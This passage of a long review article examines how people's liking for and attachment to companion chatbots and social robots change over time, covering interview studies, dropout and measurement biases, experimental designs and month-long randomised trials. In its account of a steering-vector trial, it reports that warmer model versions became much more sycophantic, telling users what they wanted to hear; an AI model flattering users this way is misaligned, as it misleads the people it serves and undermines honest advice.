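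The study also can't show that chatbots made anyone unhappy. The second survey measured chatbot use, human company and well-being at the same time, and the first did not ask about human company. Someone whose best friend moves away may see fewer people, talk to a chatbot more and feel worse, even if the chatbot is helping. Chatbot use in the first survey had no significant direct association with well-being a year later. When the researchers simulated chatbot use at points between the two surveys, its association with well-being weakened as they gave more weight to the earlier measurement. These results are at least as consistent with unhappy people turning to chatbots as with chatbots slowly harming people over a year of use.

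Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that two surveys are too few to separate influences that may run both ways. Their result agrees in direction with *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a four-week trial of 981 people in which those who used a chatbot more had worse outcomes, but both studies compare people who chose how much to use a chatbot.

### How AI romances begin and end

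Interviews can give the reasons behind such changes. For *The Arc of Artificial Romance*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people aged 18 to 26 who were or had been in a romantic relationship with a chatbot. Twelve also chose and annotated screenshots of key moments. Some participants used companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI, and others used general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

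Chen and Hiniker describe four stages in users' relationships with chatbots. Relationships formed when people were lonely, stressed by exams, keen to explore a fantasy or curious after seeing a video on social media. They deepened because the chatbot was always available and required little in return. One woman went from chatting for about two hours a day to chatting from when she woke up until she fell asleep. Her use rose well after the novelty of a first conversation, whereas habituation predicts that it would fall.

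Thirteen of the 16 participants later had conflicts with their companion, and seven broke up with it. The causes included lost chats, memory failures and updates that changed the companion's manner. One man stopped telling his companion about arguments with his mother because he would have had to explain everything again first. Some people ran out of things to talk about, and one woman ended a relationship because it lacked depth. She said her companion could discuss a film only by searching the web, without having seen it.

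Other relationships ended because the user's life had improved. One man no longer needed his companion once his exams were over. A woman who had turned to a chatbot after a breakup deleted the app about two months later, when she was seeing more of her friends. Children who outgrew their reading robot also used it less because they no longer needed it.

Five of the seven people who broke up with their companion later went back. One returned after about a year because he was lonely, much like the student who went back to her robot kitten in quarantine. At the time of the interviews, ten relationships were continuing, and all of them had lasted more than three months. Six had ended, four of them within three months. A study that recruits only current users will therefore tend to miss short relationships.

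Expectations drifted in several directions, and, as on the Spanish hospital ward, familiarity did not make people's beliefs more accurate. One woman who had hoped her relationship would last forever came to regard her companion as "a free therapy option". Other people's beliefs about what a chatbot could be grew stranger. Four of the 16 participants suggested that their companion might exist beyond the screen, in this life or the next, and one man cycling home in tears stopped to look around in case his companion had come to find him.

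Participants' expectations of other people also changed. Several had learned that they wanted a partner who listens. One man wished for a partner who was "a little more obedient", though he knew this was unrealistic. A woman said that after such an ideal relationship, she could probably accept a marriage without love. Surveys of satisfaction with the chatbot would not measure this change, because it concerns what people want from humans.

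Chen and Hiniker recruited partly from online communities about AI companions and relied heavily on participants' memories, so their numbers are weak evidence of how common these experiences are. People may also recall a messy history as a neat story with a beginning, a crisis and a reunion, particularly when the interviewer's questions follow that order.

### Whether these bonds are attachment

Researchers disagree about whether to call such bonds attachment or addiction. A critical review published in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* in 2026 concludes that the studies it examined do not establish either. Hwang and colleagues, by contrast, interpret their own data as showing that companionship can form after just a few exchanges, and they warn that even a plain chatbot can foster attachment and dependence.

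Their ratings support the sceptics, however. After a single conversation with Study Bot, participants rated their attachment to it at 4.63, almost as high as the 4.84 for their own companions. They rated tolerance at 3.72, against 3.80 for their own companions. In addiction research, tolerance means needing more of something to get the same effect, and nobody can develop that in one session. The questionnaire must have measured something else, perhaps a general fondness for chatbots or participants' feelings for the companion they already had. If so, a high score for Replika or Character.AI may not show attachment to that particular companion either. The questionnaires still have some value, because relationship intensity differed more, at 3.23 for Study Bot after the first chat and 3.98 for people's own companions.

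The interviews contain more convincing signs. One woman skipped classes and stopped studying for exams to talk to her companion. Another couldn't stay away from hers for more than a few days and said it "feels like taking drugs". A third called her relationship an addiction and felt guilty about it. These accounts include harm, failed attempts to stop and distress on stopping, which a rating of fondness does not measure. But missing someone is also a normal part of friendship, and several users went back to their companions because they had no one else to talk to. The woman who felt guilty also said her companion made her more confident and more patient, so hers is not a clear case of wanting without liking.

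Part of the disagreement is about what a relationship requires. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* assesses chatbots against more than 50 years of research on close relationships, and Zhang and colleagues cite it when they point out that human relationships involve reciprocity, mutual investment and shared experience. A chatbot that has never seen the film falls short of that standard, whatever its user feels. Hwang and colleagues use attachment in a narrower sense, in which a person comes to see a partner as safe and reliable. Someone can be attached in this sense to a chatbot that gives nothing back, as long as it seems safe and reliable. The feeling can weaken when the chatbot stops being reliable, as with the young man who gave up explaining his rows with his mother.

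## Dropout, updates and other causes of apparent decline

People who give up a companion app usually disappear from the figures for its average user, so average use can rise while the app is losing people. Use can also appear to fall when nobody has tired of the app. To tell whether a curve shows novelty decay, researchers have to rule out many other causes or design the study so that those causes cancel out.

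### Who is left to measure

Suppose 1,000 people start using a chatbot. Of these, 600 are casual users who have 2 sessions a week and 400 are keen users who have 10. Then every casual user leaves, and the keen users carry on as before.

| | At the start | After the casual users leave |
|---|---|---|
| People using the chatbot | 1,000 | 400 |
| Sessions a week, in total | 5,200 | 4,000 |
| Average per active user | 5.2 | 10 |
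| Average per original user | 5.2 | 4 |

The average per active user has nearly doubled, although nobody who stayed has changed. The average per original user has fallen by 23%, which looks as if everyone had lost a little interest. The second average is the right measure of how much the people who tried the chatbot use it. A researcher who wants to know whether interest faded among the 400 who stayed should compare their figures with their own earlier ones, which are 10 in both periods.

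Averaging only over active users can reverse a study's conclusion. Simionato, Tonon and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Cohort Inference for Long-Term Effects and Lifetime Value*, simulated what happens when a streaming service puts adverts between videos. They took 14 days of real click records from 41,768 users and added an artificial effect, in which people click more at first and then ignore the adverts, while some leave the service. Clicks per active user rose by 0.32 in the first week, and the estimated long-term effect was close to zero, at 0.02. When the researchers also counted the clicks lost through departures, the total effect over users' remaining time was −0.70. The simulation shows that the usual average would miss such a loss, but not how common such losses are, because the researchers built the departures in.

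In chatbot trials, the people who leave often differ from those who stay. *Effectiveness of Topic-Based Chatbots on Mental Health Self-Care and Mental Well-Being* reports on 285 people, of whom 51 had dropped out by the one-month follow-up. The dropouts had an average starting depression score of 9.57, compared with 7.03 for the others, which puts the starting average for all 285 at about 7.48. A researcher who compared that average with the later scores of the 234 who stayed would find an improvement of 0.45 points even if nobody's score had changed. Comparing the 234 with their own starting scores avoids this error, but significantly more people left the chatbot group than the control group, so the two groups may no longer have been alike.

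Dropout can also bias results in the opposite direction. In *Engagement and Effectiveness of a Healthy-Coping Intervention via Chatbot for University Students*, 30 of 71 students had left by the end, including 5 of the 10 with minimal anxiety and 5 of the 14 with severe anxiety. These subgroups are tiny, but they are a reason not to assume that the most distressed people leave first. Chatbot users also don't always drop out at a higher rate than controls. *Conversational Agents in the Treatment of Mental Health Problems*, a review, describes a study that lost about 88% of its control group and 24% of its chatbot group.

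Dropout from a study may have nothing to do with boredom. *Using Chatbot Technology to Improve Brazilian Adolescents' Body Image and Mental Health* describes a trial that assigned 858 adolescents to a chatbot and had lost 503 of them by the first assessment after the intervention. But 531 of the 858 never opened the chatbot, so possibly none of the 503 had tried it.

Recruitment can create a false decline even if nobody leaves. Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *On Heavy-user Bias in A/B Testing*, give the example of a website with 100 people who visit every day and 100 who visit on half of all days. A one-day test includes about 150 people, two thirds of them daily visitors, and all 150 have by definition visited on 100% of the test's days. If the test runs for a few weeks, it includes nearly all 200 people, and the average share of days visited falls towards 75%, although no one's habits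 have changed.

A similar drop appears in any log that begins with a person's first conversation. Someone who talks to a café robot on one working day in five is certain to talk to it on day one, because the log begins then, but has only a 20% chance of doing so on each later working day. Leaving out the first day removes this particular drop.

### A checklist for falling curves

| Cause | How it can imitate novelty decay | How it can hide it | A check |
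|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | Keen users leave first | Casual or disappointed users leave first | Compare people with their own earlier scores |
| Product updates | A change makes the agent worse | A new feature revives interest | Keep a random group on the old version |
| Season and life events | Holidays, exams, new friends | Bad weather, illness, loneliness | Start similar groups on different dates |
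| Technical faults | Breakdowns, missing logs | Repeated attempts count as use | Record errors and test the logging |
| Learned efficiency | People need fewer attempts | Skilled users find new uses | Count finished tasks and return visits |
| Questionnaire fatigue | Hurried, less generous answers | People repeat last week's answers | Survey a random group less often |
| Being studied | Dutiful early use wears off | Reminders keep people going | Contact a random group less often |
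| Chance | An unusually high start | An unusually high finish | Compare two groups that get the same agent |

**Updates** make it unclear what people are responding to. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop of 26 specialists in online experiments, who pointed out that many long experiments test a product that keeps changing. The result at month six then reflects the whole sequence of versions each user has seen. An algorithm that learns from its users can also change without anyone updating it, so a list of release dates is an incomplete record of the changes.

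An update can also raise use by confusing people. On the msn.com home page, Microsoft replaced a button for its webmail, Outlook.com, with one that opened the Mail app. Clicks rose by 28%, but the increase shrank rapidly from day to day. Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty and Primacy*, believe that people kept clicking because they expected their webmail. Microsoft ended the test early to avoid annoying users. Some of the heavy first-week use of a voice assistant might likewise come from people trying to work out why it did not do what they wanted.

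**Learned efficiency** matters because less use can mean a better agent. When a bug gave users of Microsoft's search engine, Bing, very poor results, the number of queries per person rose by more than 10%, since people had to search again. Kohavi, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments*, therefore split the monthly total into three parts:

queries = users × visits per user × queries per visit

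They wanted more visits per user but fewer queries per visit, as long as people found what they needed. The same distinction works for a voice assistant. If commands per visit fall while people come back as often as before, the assistant may be understanding them the first time. The distinction is less useful for a companion chatbot, because conversation is the purpose of the visit. The review *Conversational Agents for Body Weight Management* mentions a study in which average conversation length fell from 170 characters in the first week to 138 in the second. Users may have been losing interest or learning how little they needed to type.

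**Technical faults** can affect the measurement as well as the agent. In another Microsoft test, a piece of code slowed Bing slightly and recorded clicks rose, although people were not clicking more. Some browsers drop the message that reports a click when the user moves to another page, and the delay gave that message time to arrive. If a later update had removed the delay, recorded clicks would have fallen even if people had kept clicking at the same rate.

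**Questionnaire fatigue** is hard to rule out when every participant fills in the same forms. Irritation with Study Bot's long weekly form could have lowered ratings in the second week, but it would not explain the later recovery.

People may also behave differently because researchers are watching, which is often called the Hawthorne effect. Kohavi and colleagues link the name to short-lived improvements like those that follow a new design. In most home studies, the effects of being watched and of novelty can't be separated because the robot and the researchers arrive on the same day.

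**Chance** produces more false trends than experimenters tend to expect. Kohavi and colleagues concluded that most of the novelty effects and most of the primacy effects that Microsoft's teams suspected were statistical artefacts. In a primacy effect, the response grows as people get used to a change. They plotted the running average of the difference between two groups that saw exactly the same thing. It began well below zero and climbed for four days, as it might in a primacy effect, then settled near zero. When there is no real difference, the first day's result has a 67% chance of lying outside the range that contains 95% of results after 21 days.

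The specialists at the 2026 workshop, by contrast, mostly agreed that novelty effects are common. This was their professional judgement, and Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that there is little systematic public evidence on how effects change over time. Both views may be right if real novelty effects are common and false ones are even more common. In any case, chance can affect the results far more in a study of seven speaker owners than in a test on a search engine.

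### Comparing new and long-exposed users

Comparing newcomers with long-standing users on the same date controls for season, news and updates. For example, researchers could introduce a robot to two school classes in different months, then compare the classes on the same day.

Google developed a version of this method to study how people learn to ignore or notice adverts in search results. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, explain that seasonal changes and system updates can have larger effects than the learned behaviour they wanted to measure. They found it basically impossible to correct for these effects with statistical models, so they changed the experiment instead. One group of users saw a new version of the search page throughout. Each day, the researchers also showed it, for that day only, to a fresh random group from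 a large pool of people who normally saw the old version. The two groups saw the same page on the same day and differed only in what they had seen before.

Here is an example with invented figures. A companion app gives a random group of its users a feature that remembers birthdays. The "lift" is the percentage of those users who open the app on a given day, minus the percentage among users without the feature. At launch the lift is 12 points. On day 56, the company gives the feature to a second random group. The lift that day is 11 points for these new recipients and 4 for people who have had the feature since launch. The total fall is

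12 − 4 = (12 − 11) + (11 − 4) = 1 + 7.

One point is due to the date, because on day 56 the feature was worth slightly less even to someone who had just received it. The other seven points are due to exposure.

Sadeghi and colleagues propose a simpler method for experiments in which everyone starts together. It takes the change among users with the feature and subtracts the change among users without it, a technique called difference-in-differences:

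(T₅₆ − T₁) − (C₅₆ − C₁)

T is the percentage opening the app among users with the feature, C is the percentage among users without it, and the numbers are days. In the example this gives 4 − 12 = −8, so the method attributes all eight points to exposure. Sadeghi and colleagues accept this weakness, which they think rarely matters much in practice. Their method needs no extra groups and can usually detect smaller changes. Assuming that the weakness rarely matters is reasonable for a button on a web page but riskier for a robot in a school, where more children came to play when it rained.

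Both methods measure the effect of exposure, which is broader than the novelty effect. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) found that people learned to ignore or notice adverts depending on the quality of those they had already seen. If novelty alone had caused the change, responses should have faded regardless of quality. The users were learning what to expect, so the result looks more like expectation drift. The seven points in the example could likewise include boredom, disappointment or a user's realisation that she does not need help remembering birthdays.

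An effect may fade without users learning anything. In one of Sadeghi and colleagues' examples, a Microsoft application showed some users a special page instead of the regular one the first time they opened it after an update. Views of the regular page were 5% lower in the first three days, but by the third week the difference was about 1% and no longer statistically significant. The researchers present this as user learning. But the special page appeared only once, so the views it displaced would have become a smaller share of the total as people kept using the application.

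### Where the comparison fails for social agents

The comparison assumes that chance decides who starts early and who starts late. Users of companion apps usually choose when to start, and people who sign up in the first week after launch may be keener on chatbots than those who sign up a year later. A researcher who simply compares early and late starters will confuse the effect of longer use with that of greater initial enthusiasm.

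It also assumes that the long-exposed group still contains everyone who began in it. Sadeghi and colleagues warn that people with the most days of exposure are probably the most loyal. Running the experiment for longer does not solve this. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* (Dmitriev, Frasca and colleagues, 2016) includes survivorship bias among the problems of long tests. For measures of use, a good remedy is to count people who have left as zero. Liking is harder to measure, because someone who has stopped using a chatbot may still like it. Researchers have to keep questioning people after they leave, as Sung's team did with households that had stopped using their Roomba.

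A more basic difficulty is that both groups must meet the same agent. Two people can see the same search page on the same day, but a companion that has stored eight weeks of conversation differs from the one a newcomer meets, even if both run on the same software. If long-standing users rate theirs lower, they may be tired of it, or the companion may be bringing up old arguments. If they rate it higher, its memory may have raised B and hidden a decline in N. Switching off the memory for randomly chosen members of both groups would make the agents more alike, but it would remove what some users valued most, and lost memories were among the reasons people gave for breaking up with a chatbot.

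For the same reason, Google's daily rotation would not work. People hardly notice one day of slightly different adverts, but they would notice if their companion's personality changed from one day to the next. A person's first meeting with a robot also can't be repeated. The practical alternative is to give the agent to randomly chosen groups in successive months, which requires many more participants than most robot studies have had.

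The groups must also not influence each other. A child who gets the robot in November may have heard about its secrets from a friend who got it in September, so she is not entirely new to it. Researchers also need to be able to tell participants apart and recognise those who return. Sadeghi and colleagues mention people who delete their cookies, the small files by which websites recognise a browser, and so re-enter the experiment as new participants. The RoboCafé robot had the same problem with the regular who typed gibberish. On a shared smart speaker, a guest's first command can be mistaken for another from the owner.

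### A curve for each person

With too few people for several starting groups, researchers can still make better use of repeated measurements. A growth-curve model estimates a separate trajectory for each participant as well as an average one. In the simplest version, the score of person i at time t is

yᵢ(t) = (a + aᵢ) + (b + bᵢ)t + error.

Here a is the average starting level and b the average change per week, while aᵢ and bᵢ are this person's differences from those averages. The model estimates all four together, and if someone attended only two sessions, it pulls their line towards the group's average, because two points are weak evidence of a personal trend. Researchers can replace the straight line with a curve that falls steeply and then flattens, the shape expected from habituation.

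With a few weeks of data on each user before the casual users left, such a model would correctly show the 600 casual users steady at 2 sessions and the 400 keen users steady at 10, with no average change. It can also distinguish a slight decline in everyone from a collapse in a few, as among the Swedish pupils with a robot tutor.

Laban, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Coping with Emotional Distress via Self-Disclosure to Robots*, collected the kind of data these models need. People caring for a relative or friend talked to the humanoid robot Pepper ten times over five weeks. On average, they told it more about themselves over time and found it increasingly social, competent and comforting. With three sessions, one bad day can determine the slope of a person's line, but ten are enough to examine whether most caregivers warmed to Pepper or a few warmed to it a great deal.

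Growth-curve models usually assume that dropout depends only on a person's earlier scores and the other variables in the model. Suppose a woman rates her chatbot 6 out of 7, then 5, and then leaves the study. The model will project a gentle decline. If she left because the chatbot forgot her sister's name, and she would now rate it 1, the model will overestimate her ratings from then on.

These models also cannot separate the effect of exposure from that of the calendar date when everyone starts together. If all the participants receive their robot on the first of September, their eighth week with it always falls in late October. Their curves may fall because the robot is no longer new or because the children are back at school, and modelling cannot determine which. Using even two starting dates a month apart would help separate these effects.

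## Controlled trials lasting several weeks

If a trial randomly assigns people to a warm or a cold chatbot, both groups live through the same weeks. The season is therefore unlikely to explain a gap between them that narrows over the month, even when everyone starts on the same day. The trial can't separate N from B in either group's response, but it can show whether a preference for one kind of agent over another lasts.

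### A chatbot with adjustable warmth

In the spring of 2025, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues recruited 2,028 UK adults for *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). The sample matched the census on age, gender and race. Every weekday for four weeks, participants talked for five to ten minutes with Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta. With some participants, the model joked, expressed emotions, claimed experiences of its own and gradually disclosed more about itself, while with others it was formal and impersonal.

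The researchers set this warmth inside the model. As a language model processes text, each of its layers represents the text as long lists of numbers, called activations. Kirk's team trained a steering vector, a list of the same length, so that adding it made relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made them less likely. During the trial they changed the activations at one middle layer:

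h′ = h + λv

Here h stands for the original activations, v for the steering vector and λ for the dose. Each participant got one of five doses: −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. A dose of 0 left the model unchanged.

Written instructions would have been simpler than steering, but users can override them during a conversation. When simulated users asked for a different style halfway through, models with written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking. Steered models shifted by less than 0.25 points, though at doses slightly stronger than those in the trial. This stability matters in a month-long study because participants might otherwise have gradually reshaped their chatbots, making it impossible to distinguish changes in the person from changes in the agent. As a side effect, the vector also made warmer versions much more sycophantic, meaning that they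 told users what they wanted to hear, so the trial can't separate the effects of warmth from those of flattery.

The conversation topic and the chatbot's memory were also randomized. Half the participants talked about their emotional and personal wellbeing, while the other half debated UK policy. Half had a chatbot that remembered their earlier conversations. In a separate study, 1,506 other people had a single session and answered a follow-up survey after a month without the AI.

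### Liking over 20 sessions

After each conversation, participants rated the AI from 0 to 100 on how engaging, likeable and helpful it was. In the first session, the warm versions (doses above 0) scored 11 points higher for engagingness than the cold ones. By the 20th session, the lead was 4 points. Ratings of the warm versions fell by 0.17 points a session, while ratings of the cold ones rose by 0.19, so over the 19 steps from first session to last the gap closed by

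19 × (0.17 + 0.19) ≈ 6.8 points.

Kirk and colleagues describe the fall as habituation, but the fall accounts for only 3.2 of the 6.8 points. The rest came from people growing to like the cold versions more. That increase is consistent with the mere-exposure effect, but it could also fit expectation drift if people who had hoped for a chattier AI came to want less from it. Because the researchers fitted straight lines, we can't tell from the slopes whether the decline was steep at first and then levelled off, as habituation predicts.

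The warm and cold versions were about equally helpful on average (a difference of 0.22 points), and the difference did not change significantly over the month. Emotional conversations became less helpful relative to policy debates, by 0.28 points a session or about 5 points by the end. They also began 2.6 points ahead of policy debates on engagingness, but this lead shrank by roughly 0.2 points a session, and by the last week they were slightly behind according to the straight-line estimates.

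Novelty decay could explain this, but so could the list of topics. Participants picked each day's subject from a list of 25. Someone with one serious worry would probably choose it early and be left with less pressing matters by the fourth week. The policy debaters also had a list of 25, but running out of personal problems may reduce interest more than running out of policies.

Engagingness peaked at a warmth dose of 0.5, and the full dose put some people off. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released from 2023 to 2025 and found that the median 2025 model was about as warm as Llama at a dose of 0.28.

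Repeated conversations with a social agent can also make people respond more strongly. In *Building Long-Term Human–Robot Relationships* (Laban, Kappas and colleagues, 2023), 39 people talked to the robot Pepper by video call twice a week for five weeks. Over the sessions, they told it more about themselves, found it more social and competent and its replies more comforting, and reported feeling less lonely. Only one of the 40 people recruited left, so dropout can't explain the stronger responses. A later study by the same group, also with ten sessions, found similar increases among people caring for a relative or friend.

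Pepper's task may explain part of the contrast with Mitsuku, the chatbot that soon bored students in Tilburg. Mitsuku had to sustain a conversation and often failed, whereas Pepper asked questions about everyday subjects such as health and friendships, then listened. Laban and colleagues chose this format because listening requires less conversational skill from a robot. This makes an expectation gap less likely. The topic also changed each session, so the robot was not repeating one stimulus.

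However, everyone in the 2023 study talked to Pepper, and the two groups differed only in whether the questions mentioned COVID-19. People might have opened up just as much to a recorded voice once they were used to answering personal questions on camera. Kirk's trial helps a little because it compared people who discussed their emotions with people who debated policy. Those who discussed their emotions felt 4.15 points more comfortable sharing personal thoughts in the first week and 9.26 points more comfortable by the fourth. Practice at personal conversation seems to make people more open, even while they find the conversations less engaging.

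### Sadness at the end of the week

Kirk and colleagues used separation distress as a sign of wanting, as opposed to liking. Each Friday, participants rated how much they agreed with the sentence "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week". Those with warm versions scored 6.04 points higher on average than those with cold ones. Across all versions, distress rose by 1.92 points a week, and each additional unit of dose added 0.61 points to that weekly rise.

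Participants also felt less understood over time. The measure of perceived understanding combined feeling connected, feeling understood and feeling that the AI was aware of one's thoughts. Scores were 10.34 points higher with warm versions, but fell by 1.70 points a week overall, and faster with warmer versions. Kirk and colleagues conclude that relationships with AI create a desire for company without the growing sense of mutual understanding that would satisfy it.

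This conclusion is less secure because most of the rise in distress came in the final week. On the first three Fridays, the next conversation was a weekend away, but on the fourth the conversations were over for good, so the same sentence described a much bigger loss. A straight line through four points will slope upwards even if only the last one is high. Attachment may have grown steadily during the month, or it may have formed early and become visible only at the end. The Japanese schoolchildren also gathered around Robovie after their teacher announced that it was leaving.

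Participants were also losing a paid daily activity, and 93.2% said they had enjoyed the study, so some of their sadness may have been about that. Comparing the warm and cold versions avoids this problem, since both groups lost the same activity on the same day, but the difference in slope was small and barely significant (p = 0.045).

After a month, people who had used a warm version rated themselves 5.83 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future than people who had used a cold one. In the single-session study, the difference was 1.29 points and not significant. Kirk and colleagues read this as a sign that repetition matters. The timing of the surveys could also explain it. The month-long group answered straight after their last conversation, while the single-session group answered about a month after theirs, so a single session may have had an effect that faded before the survey.

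The other measure, a behavioural one, was whether participants said goodbye to their AI at the end or finished immediately. Because the wage was fixed, saying goodbye took extra time for no extra pay. Overall, 44% said goodbye, and the odds were about twice as high after a month as after a single session. But participants were not randomly assigned to the two studies, and people who complete 20 sessions may be more conscientious or polite than people who sign up for one. The rate of goodbyes did not differ significantly between warm and cold versions, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest one. Of the people who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt more negative about it afterwards.

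### The 23% who wanted it more and liked it less

Kirk and colleagues tested whether liking and wanting diverged within individuals. They estimated one trend line for each participant's liking and another for their separation distress, then grouped participants by the directions of the two lines.

| | Distress rising | Distress falling |
|---|---|---|
| Liking rising | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking falling | 23.0% | 18.1% |

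The researchers regard the 23.0% in the lower left as showing signals of dependency, which is a lot to infer from two slopes. They sorted people without considering how steep the lines were, so someone whose liking for the AI fell by one point over the month counts as liking it less. Their method also pulls each person's line towards the group's average, as growth-curve models do, and average distress was rising because of the last Friday. Some people whose distress barely changed will therefore have been placed in the rising column.

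It also helps to ask how many people would fall into that cell if liking and wanting had nothing to do with each other. Liking fell for 41.1% of participants and distress rose for 68.2%, so the answer is

0.411 × 0.682 ≈ 28%.

In this trial, liking and distress tended to move together, and the divergence between them that worries researchers was less common than expected by chance.

The comparison between randomly assigned groups is more informative. The researchers estimate that one additional person shows the pattern for every 23 who use a warm version instead of a cold one. Together with their odds ratio of 1.28, this implies that roughly 25% of people with warm versions showed it, compared with 21% of people with cold ones. Most people who showed the pattern with a warm chatbot would probably have shown it with a cold one. The gap was larger between people who discussed their emotions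 with a warm version (roughly 27%) and people who debated policy with a cold one (roughly 18%). So warmth and personal topics appear to make the pattern more common, but they cause much less of it than the headline figure of 23% suggests.

### What people did once the pay stopped

Kirk and colleagues paid participants £12 an hour, with bonuses for completed weeks, and allowed them to miss one session a week. This kept 91% of those who had started talking to the AI until the last day, with no difference between versions, so dropout is very unlikely to have shaped the curves. But it also largely removed quitting, the most common response to boredom. The ratings therefore come from people who had agreed to use the chatbot and might not have opened it on their own.

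Assigned sessions can make use look steady. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, 981 Americans were asked to use ChatGPT, then running on GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They averaged 5.32 minutes a day, and this figure hardly changed over the four weeks. But the researchers excluded anyone who missed the task three days running in any week or averaged fewer than ten messages per session, so people who lost interest and stopped could not lower the average. In all, 2,539 people had enrolled.

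The differences between randomly assigned groups in that trial are a better guide to what holds people's attention. Participants spent 6.16 minutes a day with an expressive voice chatbot, 5.56 with a neutral voice and 4.35 with text, although the researchers had to estimate the text times from the messages. People who could talk about anything spent about a minute longer than those given a set topic each day.

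*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* followed participants after their required activity ended. For 21 days, one group chatted with Replika for at least ten minutes a day, while the other played *New York Times* word games, including Wordle. While they were being paid, the two groups took part about equally often, at 6.60 and 6.62 days a week. Four weeks after the study, 65 people from each group answered a follow-up survey.

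| | Replika | Word games |
|---|---|---|
| Answered the follow-up | 65 | 65 |
| Carried on after the study | 14 (22%) | 40 (62%) |
| Still doing so at the follow-up | 6 (9%) | 26 (40%) |

Almost daily use during the three weeks did not predict the later difference between the groups. Missing answers can't reverse the result, because even if all 13 nonrespondents in the Replika group had carried on and none of the 12 in the games group had, the rates would be 35% for Replika and 52% for the games. People also didn't simply stop doing whatever they had been paid to do, since most of the games group kept playing.

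The result is weaker evidence that companion chatbots are not habit-forming. Wordle is unusually good at bringing people back, and some participants may have played it before. The Replika users had not sought out a companion, and the researchers had asked them to avoid sharing sensitive information, which may have kept the conversations shallow. Even so, six of the 65 were still chatting a month later. But the trial does give reason for caution about Kirk's question on future companionship, because it is much easier to say you are more likely to seek an AI companion than to open the app every day.

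### Loneliness and well-being

People who used a warm chatbot for a month were in no better psychological health afterward than people who used a cold one. Kirk and colleagues combined questionnaires on depression, anxiety, well-being, loneliness and social ties into two scores, one for emotional health and one for social health. The difference between warm and cold versions was 0.00 standard deviations for emotional health (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05) and 0.04 for social health (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals are narrow enough to rule out all but small average effects. Immediately after a conversation, warm versions improved people's mood by 2.53 points more than cold ones, but this advantage shrank by 0.12 points per session.

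Both groups had a chatbot, so comparing them can't show whether talking to one is better than not doing so. The researchers therefore also compared them with people in the single-session study. People who had debated policy for a month ended with somewhat better emotional health than people who had talked to the AI once (0.09 standard deviations), while those who had discussed their feelings ended no better off (0.01). (The interval printed for the first figure, 0.08 to 0.25, is too lopsided for an ordinary regression, so at least one of these numbers is probably wrong.) Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations may carry an opportunity cost. But people were not randomly assigned to the two studies, so the benefit of debating policy could also reflect a difference between people who volunteer for a month and people who volunteer for an hour. The comparison within the month-long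 study is sounder. In that study, emotional conversations left people 0.06 standard deviations worse off than policy debates, a very small difference.

The Replika trial had a comparison group without a chatbot and found no significant overall difference in loneliness, social health or relationships. With 155 people finishing, it could have missed small effects. On days 7 and 14, however, Replika users expressed a stronger wish for company and support, at about 1.9 on a five-point scale compared with 1.5 for the players in the comparison group. The difference had gone by day 21, so a two-week trial would not have shown that it was temporary.

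Replika users who saw the chatbot as more humanlike tended to report larger effects, mostly good ones, on their relationships with family and friends (a correlation of 0.52). But people who saw the word games as more humanlike also tended to report larger effects (0.33), so part of the link may come from the way some people answer questionnaires.

In the ChatGPT trial, loneliness and time spent with other people both fell slightly over the month. The researchers note that holidays or the season could explain both changes, since the trial had no group without a chatbot. Voice users ended slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent than text users who spent the same time chatting, but this advantage disappeared among heavy users. However, voice itself led people to chat for longer, so random assignment no longer ensures that voice and text users with equal chatting time are otherwise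 similar.

The two big trials' results on personal topics seem to conflict. In the ChatGPT trial, people who discussed personal topics ended slightly less dependent than people who talked about whatever they liked. In Kirk's trial, emotional conversations raised reliance by 8.61 points, but the comparison group argued about policy. The trials also used different measures. Kirk and colleagues asked whether people used the AI's advice and wished they could discuss problems with it between sessions, while the ChatGPT researchers asked about craving and distress. The ChatGPT researchers first measured dependence after a week of use, so their baseline already included any change during that week, when the novelty effect should be strongest.

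### Beliefs about AI and the choice of whom to talk to

Repeated conversation also changed what people thought an AI was. On a scale from tool to friend, people rated warm versions 14.48 points closer to friend than cold ones, although most still leaned towards tool. The difference had appeared by the end of the first week and did not grow significantly afterwards, so this expectation drift was fast and may have finished within a few conversations.

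Beliefs about AI in general also changed. After a month of use, people who had a warm version rated AI assistants 11.01 points higher on seeming conscious and 4.93 points higher on actually being conscious than people who had a cold version. A single session had no detectable effect on ratings of actual consciousness a month later. As with future companionship, either repeated use or the longer delay before the survey could explain the difference between a month of use and a single session.

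*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a policy article, reports that a month of routine conversation with AI reduced people's preference for seeking support from humans by 10.3% and increased their preference for seeking it from AI by 11.6%. The article cites the ChatGPT trial of 981 people, whose 2025 report had concentrated on loneliness, socialising, dependence and problematic use. The full results on support came out two months after the article, as the last of four studies in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026). All three publications describe the same participants, so they amount to one piece of evidence.

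Before and after the 28 days, participants said whom they would choose for "venting/talking about personal issues". The options were a chatbot, a human online, a human in person and no preference, and participants could pick more than one. The table gives the percentages who chose AI and who chose a human, whether online or in person.

| Assigned topic | AI, before | AI, after | Human, before | Human, after |
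|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6 | 43.2 | 82.6 | 72.3 |
| Anything | 24.9 | 34.4 | 80.5 | 75.1 |
| Non-personal | 20.2 | 19.0 | 83.1 | 81.6 |

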